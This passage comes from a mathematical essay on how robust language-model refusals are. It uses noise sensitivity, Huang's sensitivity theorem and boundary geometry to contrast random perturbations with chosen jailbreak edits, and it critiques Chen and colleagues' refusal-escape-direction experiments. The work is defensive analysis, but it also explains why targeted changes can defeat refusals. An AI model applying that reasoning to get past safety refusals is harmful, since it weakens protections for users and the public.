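The factor in brackets is the conditional flip rate for refusals: the probability that noise changes the output, given that the function was refusing. At $\delta = 0.05$ the two quantities move in opposite directions as $k$ grows:

| Order $k$ | Noise sensitivity | Conditional flip rate when refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
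| 3 | 0.036 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.014 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 64% |

A conjunction can be stable on average but fragile when it fires because random inputs almost never trigger it. Out of a million random inputs, a conjunction of order 10 refuses about 977. Noise turns roughly 392 of these refusals into answers and about as many answers into refusals, so the output changes on fewer than 800 of the million inputs.

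The Fourier expansion gives the same picture. A conjunction equals

$$f(x) = -1 + 2\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1 + x_i}{2},$$

so after multiplying out, every non-empty product of inputs has the coefficient $2^{1-k}$. For $k = 10$ that is $1/512$, and 99.6% of the weight is at level 0. The repaired version of premise 3, about functions with most of their weight at high levels, therefore doesn't cover conjunctions either.

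No kind of noise could make the conjunction's noise sensitivity large. O'Donnell sets as an exercise the bound $\text{NS}_\delta[f] \le 2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that receive the rarer output. The bound holds because the outputs on $x$ and $y$ can differ only if one of the two inputs receives the rarer output. For the conjunction of order 10, the bound is about 0.002. If $y$ were independent of $x$, the outputs would differ with probability $2\,\Pr[f = 1]\,\Pr[f = -1]$, which is also about 0.002 here. Minzer uses this probability as the benchmark for complete sensitivity. At $\delta = 0.05$, the conjunction's noise sensitivity is 40% of its benchmark, while a single bit's is only 10% of its own.

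Mathematicians who study rarely firing functions make a similar correction. With outputs 1 and 0, noise stability is the probability that a function fires on both $x$ and $y$. Dividing this by the firing rate gives the probability that a firing input still fires after noise. *Global hypercontractivity and its applications* (2021) calls a sequence of functions noise sensitive if, at each fixed noise level, the gap between this conditional probability and the firing rate shrinks to zero. Increasingly long conjunctions meet that definition, since $(1-\delta)^k$ goes to zero. They also meet Benjamini and colleagues' older definitions of both sensitive and stable families, because those definitions don't adjust for rarity and almost constant functions satisfy both trivially.

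In *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023) ask whether the Boolean functions that common network models represent are noise sensitive or noise stable, as what they call a first step towards understanding why neural classifiers are often not robust. Under the standard definitions, however, a classifier that very rarely gives one of its outputs can have low average noise sensitivity even if small changes to the input often remove that output.

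### Three rules of degree 10

A prompt with all ten features triggers refusal under each of three rules. AND requires all ten features, 7-of-10 requires at least seven, and OR requires at least one.

All three have degree 10. To check this we need the coefficient on the product of all ten inputs, which is the average of $f(x)\,x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$. That product is $+1$ when an even number of features is missing and $-1$ when an odd number is. The rule 7-of-10 refuses 1 input with nothing missing, 10 with one feature missing, 45 with two and 120 with three, so its top coefficient is

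$$\frac{2}{1024}\left(1 - 10 + 45 - 120\right) = -\frac{168}{1024} \approx -0.16 .$$

For AND the same calculation gives $2/1024$, and for OR it gives $-2/1024$. None of these is zero.

Suppose noise deletes each feature with probability 5%. On this prompt, deletion has the same effect as flipping because every feature is already present.

| Rule | Degree | Deletions needed to break it | Share of noisy copies answered | Noise sensitivity at $\delta = 0.05$ |
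|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 10 | 1 | 40% | 0.0008 |
| 7-of-10 | 10 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.067 |
| OR | 10 | 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0008 |

Degree does not distinguish these rules, and averaged noise sensitivity ranks AND and 7-of-10 in the wrong order for this prompt. It is about 85 times higher for 7-of-10, although AND breaks about 390 times as often. Inputs close to the cut-off dominate the average. Of the 1,024 possible inputs, 7-of-10 refuses 176, and 120 of those have exactly seven features, so losing any one of them ends the refusal. AND and OR have identical noise sensitivity, even though AND is very fragile on this prompt and OR is practically unbreakable.

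The rules differ in redundancy, which is the number of features noise must remove together before the refusal fails. Backups like those Prakash and colleagues found are another form of redundancy. In a simple model, a rule refuses when five conditions all hold, and each condition holds if either of its two features is present. This rule also has degree 10, but breaking it requires deleting both features in a pair, which happens only 1.2% of the time at 5% noise.

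Among plain conjunctions, fragility rises with degree, because a conjunction needs every one of its features and each extra feature is another that can go missing. Premise 3 probably sounds right because it generalises from this family, where the degree happens to equal the number of features whose loss alone would stop the conjunction from firing.

*Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (2015) gives a stability guarantee for every input, based on sensitivity rather than degree. An input's sensitivity is the number of single flips that would change the output there. If no input has sensitivity above $s$, the output at each input is stable under random noise at rates up to some constant divided by $s$. The maximum sensitivity is 10 for both AND and OR. AND reaches it at the input with everything present, which is refused, while OR reaches it at the input with everything absent, which is not refused.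 The maximum therefore doesn't identify which refusals are fragile, and we have to check the sensitivity at the particular input.

### A function and its negation

Multiplying $f$ by $-1$ swaps refusals and answers and changes the sign of every Fourier coefficient. Minzer's formula for noise sensitivity contains only squared coefficients, so $f$ and $-f$ have the same noise sensitivity. They also have the same degree, the same influences, and the same Fourier weight at every level.

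The negation of a conjunction is a rule that answers only if all $k$ features are present. In the mystery novel example, a model might reveal the ending only if the prompt mentions a course on detective fiction, asks for a summary, and adds that the students have finished the book. These three features belong to the attack, and removing any one of them restores the refusal. If each feature is independently deleted with 5% probability, the jailbreak fails 14% of the time. With ten such features, it would fail 40% of the time.

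The theory therefore cannot distinguish "refuse only if all $k$ features are present" from "answer only if all $k$ attack features are present". Refusal is fragile under the first rule, but under the second the jailbreak is fragile and refusal is very hard to disturb by chance. Defences that add random noise to incoming prompts depend on this fragility of jailbreaks. So someone who accepted premises 1 to 3 as statements about degree and noise could equally well use them to argue that jailbreaks should rarely work.

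Both kinds of fragility can exist in one model. Suppose a model refuses when ten harm features are all present, unless ten attack features are all present too. Noise restores the refusal of a jailbroken prompt only if every harm feature survives and at least one attack feature is deleted. At a 5% deletion rate, the probability of this is $0.599 \times 0.401$, or about 24%. The same noise turns 40% of ordinary refusals into answers. Which effect is larger in a real model depends on how many features of each kind are required and how redundant they are, and neither the degree nor the averaged noise sensitivity gives this information.

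### The balance identity

Conditional flip rates in the two directions are not independent of each other. Let $r$ be the share of inputs that $f$ refuses, $q_R$ the probability that noise turns a refusal into an answer, and $q_A$ the probability that it turns an answer into a refusal. Then

$$r\, q_R = (1 - r)\, q_A .$$

For the proof, consider two inputs $u$ and $v$ that differ in $d$ of their $n$ features. The probability of drawing $u$ and then getting $v$ as its noisy copy is

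$$2^{-n}\,\delta^{d}\,(1-\delta)^{n-d}.$$

This probability depends only on $d$, so drawing $v$ first and then getting $u$ is equally likely. Summed over all pairs in which $f$ refuses $u$ and answers $v$, the probabilities total $r\,q_R$ if we start from the refused input and $(1-r)\,q_A$ if we start from the answered one, so these two quantities are equal. O'Donnell describes the same fact using a graph that joins every pair of inputs by an edge with this weight. The total weight of the edges between refused and answered inputs is the same from either side.

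We can check the single-flip version by counting. Under 7-of-10, each of the 120 inputs with exactly seven features has seven flips that would end the refusal, or 840 in total. Each of the 210 inputs with exactly six features has four flips that would start a refusal, which is also 840 in total.

Noise sensitivity is the sum of the two sides, so it equals $2r\,q_R$. For the conjunction of order 10, $r$ is $1/1024$ and $q_R$ is 40%, which gives $q_A \approx 0.04\%$. Similarly, if a model refused 1% of its inputs and symmetric noise broke 40% of those refusals, the same noise would make it refuse about 0.4% of the inputs it used to answer. A low rate of new refusals is therefore not evidence that existing refusals would survive the noise.

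The identity requires symmetric noise, but people's changes to prompts often aren't symmetric. Random typing errors turn fluent prompts into garbled ones, and almost never the reverse. Deletion is also asymmetric because it removes features without adding any. When each additional feature can only make refusal more likely, as in all three rules of degree 10, deletion never turns an answer into a refusal, so $q_A = 0$ whatever $q_R$ is.

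For such rules, symmetric noise breaks a refusal at most as often as its deletions would alone, so an upper bound for deletion also applies to flips. We can apply the noise to $x$ in two steps, first making all the deletions and then switching on the features absent from $x$ that the noise selects. If $f$ answers the final input, it must also answer the intermediate one, which has fewer features. *Approximating the noise sensitivity of a monotone Boolean function* (2019) uses this "descending-ascending" view to estimate noise sensitivity faster. Averaged over all inputs that 7-of-10 refuses, 5% deletion breaks 22% of refusals and 5% flipping breaks 19%, because flipping sometimes adds a feature that makes up for a deleted one.

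### Features that are usually present

In a collection of harmful prompts, the features that matter for refusal would be present, say, 90% of the time rather than the 50% assumed so far.

With unequal probabilities, we have to choose the noise differently. If we flip every feature with probability 5%, noisy prompts have on average 86% of the features instead of 90%, and the balance identity fails. For the conjunction of order 10, a random prompt then goes from refusal to answer with probability 14% and from answer to refusal with probability 1.3%. O'Donnell defines noise for this case by keeping each feature with probability $\rho$ and otherwise redrawing it from its own distribution. The noisy prompt then has the same distribution as the original, so the identity holds.

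When features are present 90% of the time, keeping the probability that a present feature disappears at 5%, as before, requires $\rho = 0.5$, since half of the features are redrawn and a tenth of those come out absent. The conjunction now refuses $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of prompts. Noise still breaks 40% of the refusals, but noise sensitivity is $2 \times 0.35 \times 0.40 \approx 0.28$, more than 350 times its value when features are present half the time. This increase comes entirely from the mix of prompts in the average, since the rule and its treatment of a refused prompt haven't changed.

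The weights by level move too. A present feature is still present after noise with probability $\rho + (1-\rho)p = p + \rho(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the feature occurs. A firing conjunction therefore still fires with probability

$$\left(p + \rho(1-p)\right)^k = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^{k-j} (1-p)^j\, \rho^j .$$

If we write the rule with outputs 1 and 0, the coefficient on $\rho^j$ is the share of weight at level $j$. With $k = 10$, levels 0 to 2 hold about 5% of the weight when $p = 0.5$ and 93% when $p = 0.9$. The degree is 10 in both cases, because O'Donnell's general definition depends only on how many inputs we need to combine to write the function down. So whether refusal is a "high-level" function in the sense that matters for noise depends partly on which prompts we take as typical.

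AND's conditional flip rate stays the same when the reference distribution changes, because AND refuses only when all ten features are present. For a redundant rule such as 7-of-10, the conditional rate depends on how often features are present. When they are present half the time, 5% deletion breaks 22% of refusals. When they are present 90% of the time, it breaks 3%, because most refused prompts then have more than the required seven features.

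If each feature is present half the time, any rule that refuses rarely is fragile. By the small-set expansion theorem, which O'Donnell proves, if a rule refuses a share $\alpha$ of uniformly random inputs, then a refused input is still refused after noise with probability at most $\alpha^{\delta/(1-\delta)}$. For $\alpha = 1/1024$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 69%, so any rule that refuses one random input in 1,024 loses at least 31% of its refusals, whatever its form and however much redundancy it has. This doesn't prove that refusal in models is inherently fragile, because the features must behave like fair coins for the bound to apply. Models refuse only a small share of ordinary requests, but that could be because harmful features are rare in real traffic.

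Lifshitz and Minzer (2019), in *Noise Sensitivity on the p-Biased Hypercube*, point out that more functions resist noise when features are very rare than in the uniform case. Their example is a rule that fires if any one of a list of conjunctions does, where each conjunction's length is below a fixed limit. A refusal rule could well have this form, with a list of dangerous combinations of two or three concepts each. When a conjunction of three features fires, it keeps all three under noise with probability at least $\rho^3$, so fragility here depends on the length of the individual combinations and not on how many features the function uses in total.

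Of the numbers here, only AND's conditional flip rate stays the same when features don't occur independently, provided the noise still acts on each feature separately.

### A test that uses small amounts of noise

Redundancy has a measurable signature. Take a single refused prompt with $k$ features present, delete each with probability $\delta$, and call the probability that the model then answers the break rate $B(\delta)$. Let $N_j$ be the number of sets of $j$ features whose removal turns the refusal into an answer. Each such set is exactly what noise deletes with probability $\delta^j(1-\delta)^{k-j}$, so

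$$B(\delta) = \sum_{j=t}^{k} N_j\, \delta^j (1-\delta)^{k-j} \approx N_t\, \delta^t \quad \text{for small } \delta,$$

where $t$ is the smallest number of deletions that can break the refusal. For these rules, this is the worst-case distance. Terms with more deletions shrink faster and stop mattering as the noise goes down.

For a conjunction, $t = 1$ and $N_1 = k$, so the break rate is close to $k\delta$ and halving the noise roughly halves it. For 7-of-10, $t = 4$ and $N_4 = 210$, so halving the noise cuts the break rate by a factor that approaches 16.

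| Rule | $t$ | $B$ at 5% noise | $B$ at 2.5% | $B$ at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of 10 features | 1 | 40% | 22% | 9.6% |
| Five conditions with one backup each | 2 | 1.2% | 0.31% | 0.05% |
| 7-of-10 | 4 | 0.10% | 0.007% | 0.0002% |

On a log-log graph, each row becomes a line whose slope approaches $t$ at low noise. The line's height also matters, because a refusal that depends on one decisive feature also has slope 1, but its break rate is about $\delta$, not $10\delta$. If premise 1 is right, the slope should therefore be 1 and the multiplier should be as large as the supposed number of features.

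The test has to use one prompt at a time. O'Donnell shows that noise sensitivity, averaged over random inputs, is approximately $\delta$ times the total influence for small $\delta$. Total influence is positive for every function that isn't constant, so the averaged curve has slope 1 even for 7-of-10. Pooling harmful prompts causes the same problem. If a plain conjunction of ten features applies to 1% of the prompts in a test set and 7-of-10 applies to the other 99%, then at 1% noise the conjunctions produce more than 99% of the breaks, and the pooled slope is close to 1.

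A model sometimes answers an unchanged prompt that it usually refuses, so its break rate stays above zero even without noise, and an experimenter has to measure this baseline and allow for it. High slopes also take many samples to measure because breaks are rare at low noise. At 2.5% noise, 7-of-10 breaks about once in 14,000 noisy copies.

Deleting words may not remove concepts one at a time. If each of ten concepts is lost only when two particular words are both deleted, a conjunction of those concepts has slope 2 under word deletion. A slope of 1 would show that deleting a single word can be enough to stop the refusal, but a higher slope could mean either that the refusal rule has redundancy or that the prompt expresses each concept more than once.

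## Random noise compared with a chosen change

Random noise changes features by chance, but an attacker can choose which ones to change. Suppose a rule takes 100 features as input and produces a refusal if at least one of three particular features is present, and a prompt has all three. Noise that flips each feature independently with 5% probability changes five features on average, but it breaks the refusal only if it flips all three of those features, which happens in about one noisy copy out of 8,000. An attacker who knows the rule can remove the three features and succeed every time. So a low conditional flip rate doesn't show that a refusal is hard to break on purpose.

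### Sensitivity at a point and worst-case distance

Two quantities describe a single input $x$ without averaging over noise. One is the sensitivity of $f$ at $x$, which, as before, counts the single flips that change the output:

$$s(f,x) = \#\{i : f(x^{\oplus i}) \neq f(x)\}.$$

The other is the worst-case distance, the smallest number of flips, made together, that changes the output:

$$\text{dist}(f,x) = \min\{|B| : f(x^{\oplus B}) \neq f(x)\},$$

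where $x^{\oplus B}$ is $x$ with every input in the set $B$ flipped. If the sensitivity at $x$ is at least 1, the worst-case distance is 1. If it is 0, no single flip works and the distance is at least 2. The average of $s(f,x)$ over random inputs is the total influence, so a function with low total influence can still be very sensitive at a few inputs.

Random samples are enough to estimate noise sensitivity. Finding the worst-case distance requires searching over sets of changes, and 100 features already give 161,700 sets of three. A successful attack puts an upper bound on the distance, but a failed search is only weak evidence that the distance is large.

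### Huang's theorem

Premise 3 becomes true if it claims only that some input is sensitive. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that every function of degree $d$ has an input $x$ with

$$s(f,x) \ge \sqrt d .$$

A function of degree 100 therefore has an input where at least ten single flips each change the output. Mathematicians had tried for almost thirty years to show that sensitivity must grow at least as fast as some power of the degree. The best earlier bound was roughly half the binary logarithm of the degree. For degree 10,000, that bound is about 7, while Huang's is 100.

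The proof starts with a set $S$ of $d$ inputs whose product has a non-zero coefficient. Fixing the other inputs at any values leaves a function of the $d$ inputs in $S$. Only a term containing all of $S$ and at least one fixed input could change the coefficient on $x^S$, and the original function has no such term because its degree is $d$. The smaller function therefore still has degree $d$. It also can't be more sensitive than the original.

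Let $g$ be the smaller function multiplied by $x^S$. Flipping one input reverses the sign of $x^S$, so the flip changes $f$ exactly when it leaves $g$ unchanged. The average of $g$ is the coefficient on $x^S$, which isn't zero, so $g$ takes one of its two values on more than half of the $2^d$ inputs. Let $H$ be the set of those inputs, and call two inputs neighbours if they differ in one bit. The sensitivity of $f$ at an input in $H$ is the number of its neighbours in $H$. Gotsman and Linial found this reduction in 1992.

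It remains to show that some input in $H$ has at least $\sqrt d$ neighbours in $H$. Huang builds a matrix $A$ with one row and one column per input. Its entries are $+1$ or $-1$ for neighbours and 0 otherwise, with the signs arranged so that $A^2 = dI$. Half of its eigenvalues are then $\sqrt d$ and half are $-\sqrt d$. The vectors with $Av = \sqrt d\, v$ form a space of dimension $2^{d-1}$, and the vectors that are zero outside $H$ form a space of larger dimension. The two dimensions add up to more than $2^d$, so the spaces share a non-zero vector $v$. If $x$ is the input where $v$ has its largest absolute value, then

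$$\sqrt d\,|v_x| = \Big|\sum_{y \in H,\; y \sim x} \pm v_y\Big| \le \#\{y \in H : y \sim x\}\cdot|v_x| ,$$

where $y \sim x$ means that $y$ is a neighbour of $x$. Dividing by $|v_x|$ gives the result. (Shalev Ben-David found this shorter version of the last step.)

No better general bound is possible. For example, a rule could divide 100 features into ten groups of ten and refuse when every group has at least one feature present. This rule has degree 100, but no input has more than ten features that would change the decision if flipped individually.

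The theorem doesn't specify which input is sensitive, and that input doesn't have to be a harmful prompt or any prompt a person could write. The table compares each rule's most sensitive input with the prompt that has all the features.

| Rule | Degree | Highest sensitivity at any input | Sensitivity with all features present | Worst-case distance with all features present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
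| AND of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 7-of-10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| OR of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ten groups of ten | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

OR reaches its maximum at the empty input, which it answers. The inputs where the grouped rule reaches its maximum include those with nine filled groups and one empty group, which it also answers. In such cases, the theorem identifies harmless-looking inputs that are close to being refused, which don't help someone trying to jailbreak the model.

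Sensitivity also has an upper limit. Huang cites a result of Tal which implies that a function of degree $d$ has sensitivity at most $d^2$ at every input. Sensitivity can exceed the degree. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) gives the example of a function of three inputs that returns 1 when one or two of them are present and 0 when none or all are. It has degree 2, but its sensitivity at the empty input is 3, because flipping any of the three changes the output. Combined with the guarantee from *Smooth Boolean functions are easy*, the $d^2$ limit means that a function of degree $d$ is stable at every input, including the refused ones, when the noise rate is at most some constant divided by $d^2$.

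### At most d changes from every input

The first step of Huang's proof also limits the worst-case distance. Suppose a function has degree $d$ and isn't constant, and let $x$ be any starting input. If every input outside $S$ is fixed at its value in $x$, the coefficient on $x^S$ stays the same, so the remaining function of $d$ inputs isn't constant. Some setting of those $d$ inputs therefore gives the other output, and reaching it from $x$ takes at most $d$ changes.

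Buhrman and de Wolf credit this lemma to Nisan and Smolensky and state it for the input where every bit is 0. It also holds for every other input, because swapping "present" and "absent" for a feature doesn't change the degree.

Low degree thus guarantees both stability to noise and an attack that changes few features. If a refusal function has degree 3, 1% noise changes its output on at most 3% of random inputs, but three well-chosen changes can flip it from any starting point. The set $S$ doesn't depend on $x$, so an attacker can use the same three features for every prompt, although they may have to be set to different values.

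This reverses part of the original argument. If even one refused prompt withstands every combination of nine changes, the refusal function must have degree at least ten. High degree is therefore necessary for strong resistance to chosen changes, but it isn't sufficient, as the AND function shows.

However, a changed output isn't always a jailbreak. As in the mystery novel example, removing a feature can make a request harmless, so the lemma would hold even for a perfect refusal function. The lemma doesn't show that there is an available rewording that hides a feature from the model while keeping the harmful meaning.

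### A flat boundary in many dimensions

The lemma doesn't help with real-valued inputs, where the degree is infinite, but the same gap between random noise and a chosen change has a simple geometric form. Suppose a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions separates the points that a model refuses from those it answers, and we add an independent standard normal number to each coordinate of a refused point. Only the part of this noise perpendicular to the boundary affects whether the point crosses it, and that part is a standard normal number. If the point crosses 1% of the time, the boundary must be 2.33 units away, because a standard normal number exceeds 2.33 with probability 1%.

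The noise vector has a typical length of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, but that length is spread over 4,096 directions, and only one of them leads to the boundary. An attacker who moves straight toward the boundary needs a step only about 1/27 as long.

For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate and a crossing rate $\mu$ below one half, the distance is

$$\text{dist} = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

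where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this formula to explain why image classifiers that cope well with noise still fail after tiny chosen changes. The distance grows very slowly as crossings become rarer:

| How often unit noise crosses | Distance to the boundary |
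|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 |
| 1% | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 |
| One in a million | 4.75 |
| One in a billion | 6.00 |

Even in the last row, the distance to the boundary is less than a tenth of the noise's length. If we shrink the noise to a typical length of 2.33, the same as the attack's, it crosses the boundary with probability below one in $10^{800}$.

A majority rule behaves in much the same way. Suppose the rule checks 10,001 features and triggers a refusal when at least 5,001 are present, and a prompt has 5,050. Removing 50 features ends the refusal. Random noise that flips each feature with 5% probability changes about 500 features, ten times as many, but it adds nearly as many as it removes and ends the refusal only about 2% of the time.

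### Boundaries of other shapes

Real boundaries need not be flat. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for any shape, but it gives a weaker result. Let $E$ here be the set of inputs that the model answers, and let $\mu$, again below one half, be the share of a point's noisy copies that land in $E$. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of $E$. A flat boundary is the most robust case, where the median distance equals this bound. With unit noise and a 1% crossing rate, at least half of the noisy copies are within 2.33 units of an input that the model answers.

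The bound applies to the noisy copies, not to the original prompt. Suppose a model refuses everything within 65.6 units of a prompt in 4,096 dimensions and answers everything beyond that distance. Unit noise again crosses the boundary about 1% of the time, since its length is rarely far from 64. Half of the noisy copies are within about 1.7 units of the boundary, as the inequality requires, but the original prompt is 65.6 units from it. So errors under noise don't imply that a small change to the original prompt would get an answer, unless we know something about the boundary's shape.

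For each clean test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used a gradient-guided search to look for the nearest error. They used one collection of small photographs and one of larger photographs, and for most images the distance to the error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. For one picture of a panda, the model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a "miniature poodle" error at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The search also found an error with another label at 0.024, so applying the flat-boundary formula to one wrong label doesn't give the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

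For the five models tested, the distance from a noisy image to the nearest error was already close to the isoperimetric limit, so it could increase only if the models made fewer errors in noise. A digit recogniser was an exception to the link between the two kinds of robustness, because training against attacks had made it resist small chosen changes without improving its performance in noise.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested how well random noise detects such weaknesses. In two-way classification of small photographs, a gradient-based attack changed the label of about 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. With changes up to twice as long as the successful attack, at least one worked on only 0.17% of these images. This share rose to 2.6% with changes up to five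 times as long, and to 41% with changes up to ten times as long. Two large pre-trained models were vulnerable to attack on more than 94% of images, but random changes up to ten times as long affected only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one model and 1.4% for the other.

These results confirm that chosen changes are more effective than random ones, but they don't fit a flat boundary. For the small photographs, which have 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary predicts that 2,000 random changes of ten times the attack's length would succeed on about one image in 30,000, but they succeeded on 41%. Either the attack often failed to find a smaller change that causes an error, or the boundaries curve in ways that make random changes more likely to succeed.

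Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moderately improved resistance to attacks, but Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement and a large loss of accuracy. A refusal function that has learned to ignore random garbling could therefore still be easy to attack.

### How many inputs are near a boundary

Another measure of robustness is the share of all inputs an attacker could flip with a step of length $r$. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) call this the boundary volume in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) notes that it is at most a constant times $r$ for a flat boundary and normally distributed inputs. If the boundary passes through the centre of the distribution, 8% of inputs are within 0.1 units of it. No change of that length flips the other 92%, so whether a flat boundary counts as fragile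 depends on how large a step the attacker can take.

Functions with many boundaries are much more vulnerable to a chosen change. Suppose the output is the sign of the product of 100 of the 4,096 coordinates. The output changes if any one of the 100 crosses zero, so about 55% of inputs are within 0.01 units of a boundary. Random noise with a typical length of 0.01 changes the output for only about 0.5% of inputs. Low noise sensitivity at a given length therefore doesn't imply low boundary volume at that length.

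A classifier can also contain tiny regions, which Lange and colleagues call "islands", whose output differs from their surroundings. Random noise rarely moves an input into an island, but many inputs may have one nearby. Smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, can remove the islands. An earlier method for classifiers with flat boundaries limited noise sensitivity during training, then reversed the output at isolated points, meaning those where most noisy copies get a different output from the original.

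That method doesn't extend far beyond flat boundaries. When two parallel boundaries are very close together, the thin band between them may be a legitimate part of the function, but the correction would erase it. The newer algorithm directly limits how much the underlying polynomial can vary within distance $r$ of typical points. For normally distributed inputs, if the target functions have a boundary volume of at most $Kr$ for every $r$, the algorithm learns a classifier with boundary volume at most a constant times $Kr$. Its error rate exceeds the best in the target class by at most a chosen $\varepsilon$. Accuracy and robustness to chosen changes are therefore compatible in this setting, although nobody has shown that a language model's inputs satisfy its assumptions.

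### Refusal-escape directions

Chen and colleagues apply a local version of this geometry to language models. They represent a prompt by the matrix $X$ of its token embeddings. Let $Y$ be a direction in the model's last hidden layer that leads from refusing towards answering, and let $J(X)$ contain the derivatives of that layer with respect to the input. Then $J(X)^{\top}Y$ is the change to the input that raises the answering signal fastest. Let $U(X)$ contain the input directions that affect how harmful the model takes the request to be. The refusal-escape direction is

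$$R_Y(X) = P_{U(X)^\perp}\, J(X)^{\top} Y ,$$

where $P_{U(X)^\perp}$ removes the part that lies in $U(X)$. If $R_Y(X)$ isn't zero, a small enough step along it raises the answering signal without changing the perceived harm, to a first approximation. This describes a slope, not a distance, so a prompt can have a refusal-escape direction and still be far from the boundary.

To trace where the direction comes from, Chen and colleagues work backwards through the model. At each block $t$ they split the sensitivity of the answering signal into a part $A_t$ that follows the model's reading of harm and a remainder $R_t$. The chain rule then gives

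$$R_t = B_t + J_t^{\top} R_{t+1}, \qquad B_t = P_{U_t^\perp}\, J_t^{\top} A_{t+1} .$$

Here $J_t$ contains the derivatives of block $t$, and $U_t$ is the image of $U(X)$ at that block. $B_t$ is what leaks out of the harm-related part when that part passes back through the block. Repeating the step expresses $R_0$, the refusal-escape direction, as an exact sum of these leaks and a final term. The leaks come from the model's normalisation, attention and feed-forward layers, and from the connections that carry signals past them. The final term comes from the part of $Y$ that was unrelated to perceived harm from the start. The sum is exact for any choice of $Y$ and $U(X)$, so its exactness isn't evidence that these choices capture refusal and harm correctly.

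The trade-off between safety and usefulness depends on stronger assumptions. Near harmful prompts, the model's perception of harm must depend, to first order, on a well-defined set of directions. The relevant quantities must also be real-analytic on a connected region that contains both harmful and benign inputs. If two real-analytic functions agree on a small open patch, they agree on the whole connected region. Removing every refusal-escape direction around harmful prompts therefore also determines what the attention and feed-forward layers do around benign prompts. If good benign answers require anything different, no setting of the model's parameters can both remove those directions and produce good benign answers.

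Chen and colleagues don't prove that real models meet this last condition, and they note that partial suppression may be enough in practice. The theorem rules out perfect elimination of the escape directions under its conditions, but it still allows a very good defence, because the rigidity applies only to exact agreement. For example, the function $e^{10x}$ is real-analytic, yet it is below 0.0001 for every $x < -1$ and above 20,000 at $x = 1$. Similarly, a model might almost eliminate the escape directions near harmful prompts and behave quite differently near benign ones.

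Chen and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, two Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.1 8B with five attack methods. For each combination of model and attack, they collected 100 pairs of prompts in which the model refused the original harmful prompt but answered the jailbreak. They lined up the embeddings of the two prompts, filled gaps with all-zero placeholders, and moved in a straight line from the original to the jailbreak. A separate model judged the responses along the path. With Qwen3, the model stopped refusing within the first 5% of the path in many cases. With Llama and Gemma, this usually happened later, often between 20% and 60%.

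Chen and colleagues defined $U$ using the answering signal's own sensitivity at the original prompt, so the escape direction was zero by construction before padding. After they inserted the empty placeholder tokens, a large escape direction appeared. But they had also set $U$ to zero at the new positions, so any sensitivity there automatically counted as escape. The experiment shows that the models respond to the added positions, but it doesn't independently show that changes there preserve the perceived harm.

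The escape direction also accounted for nearly all of the local movement towards answering along successful paths. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because $U$ was a single direction in a space with many thousands of dimensions, and removing one direction often changes little. All the pairs were successful jailbreaks, and Chen and colleagues leave comparisons with failed attacks and harmless rewordings to future work.

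### Small steps and available text

A user can't type a prompt that is 5% of the way from one prompt to another. Each token has one fixed embedding, so the smallest possible edit replaces or adds a whole embedding. The early failures of Qwen3 therefore don't show that an almost unchanged text would have worked.

The first 5% of the path may be a large change for the model, because each block in these models rescales the token vectors before processing them. A placeholder that has moved 5% of the way from zero to a token's embedding points in the same direction as the full embedding, so rescaling can make the two very similar. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama and Gemma also rescale their inputs and their refusals usually lasted longer.

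An attacker who can't take small steps can still gain a lot by choosing among large ones. As a rough model, suppose an input lies near a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions and an attacker replaces 20 of its tokens. Each replacement moves the input a distance $L$ in an unrelated direction, and the movements add up. A random replacement typically moves the input about $L/64$ towards the boundary or away from it, so 20 of them produce a net movement of about $4.5 \times L/64$. If the attacker picks the best of 100,000 tokens at each position, each replacement moves the input about $4.4 \times L/64$ towards the boundary, and together they move it $88 \times L/64$, about 20 times as far as random replacement.

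With only ten fluent alternatives at each position, the advantage falls to about sevenfold. The attacker also has to discard replacements that lose the harmful meaning, which reduces the advantage further. Real embeddings aren't randomly arranged and tokens affect one another, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

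## Whether language models rely on combinations of many words

According to Premise 1, refusal depends on a conjunction of many features. This would be more plausible if language models generally relied on large combinations of words. Researchers have looked for such combinations in film reviews, reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions, and combinations of a few words explained most of what they measured. But their methods could easily miss a conjunction of ten or more words, and none of these studies measured refusal.

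### Hiding words and expanding the result

In a masking experiment, the experimenter takes one prompt of $n$ words, replaces some of them with a placeholder token, and records a score, such as how strongly the model favours a particular answer. The experimenter repeats this with many different sets of words hidden. If $x_i = +1$ means that word $i$ is visible and $x_i = -1$ means that it is hidden, the score is a function $v(x)$ of $n$ yes-or-no inputs. It has a Fourier expansion, as a refusal function does, but the score can be any real number.

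Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. A method that scores each word separately credits "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although only the pair is positive. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the sentiment score is 0 when both words are hidden, $-1$ when only one is visible, and 2 when both are. The Fourier expansion is

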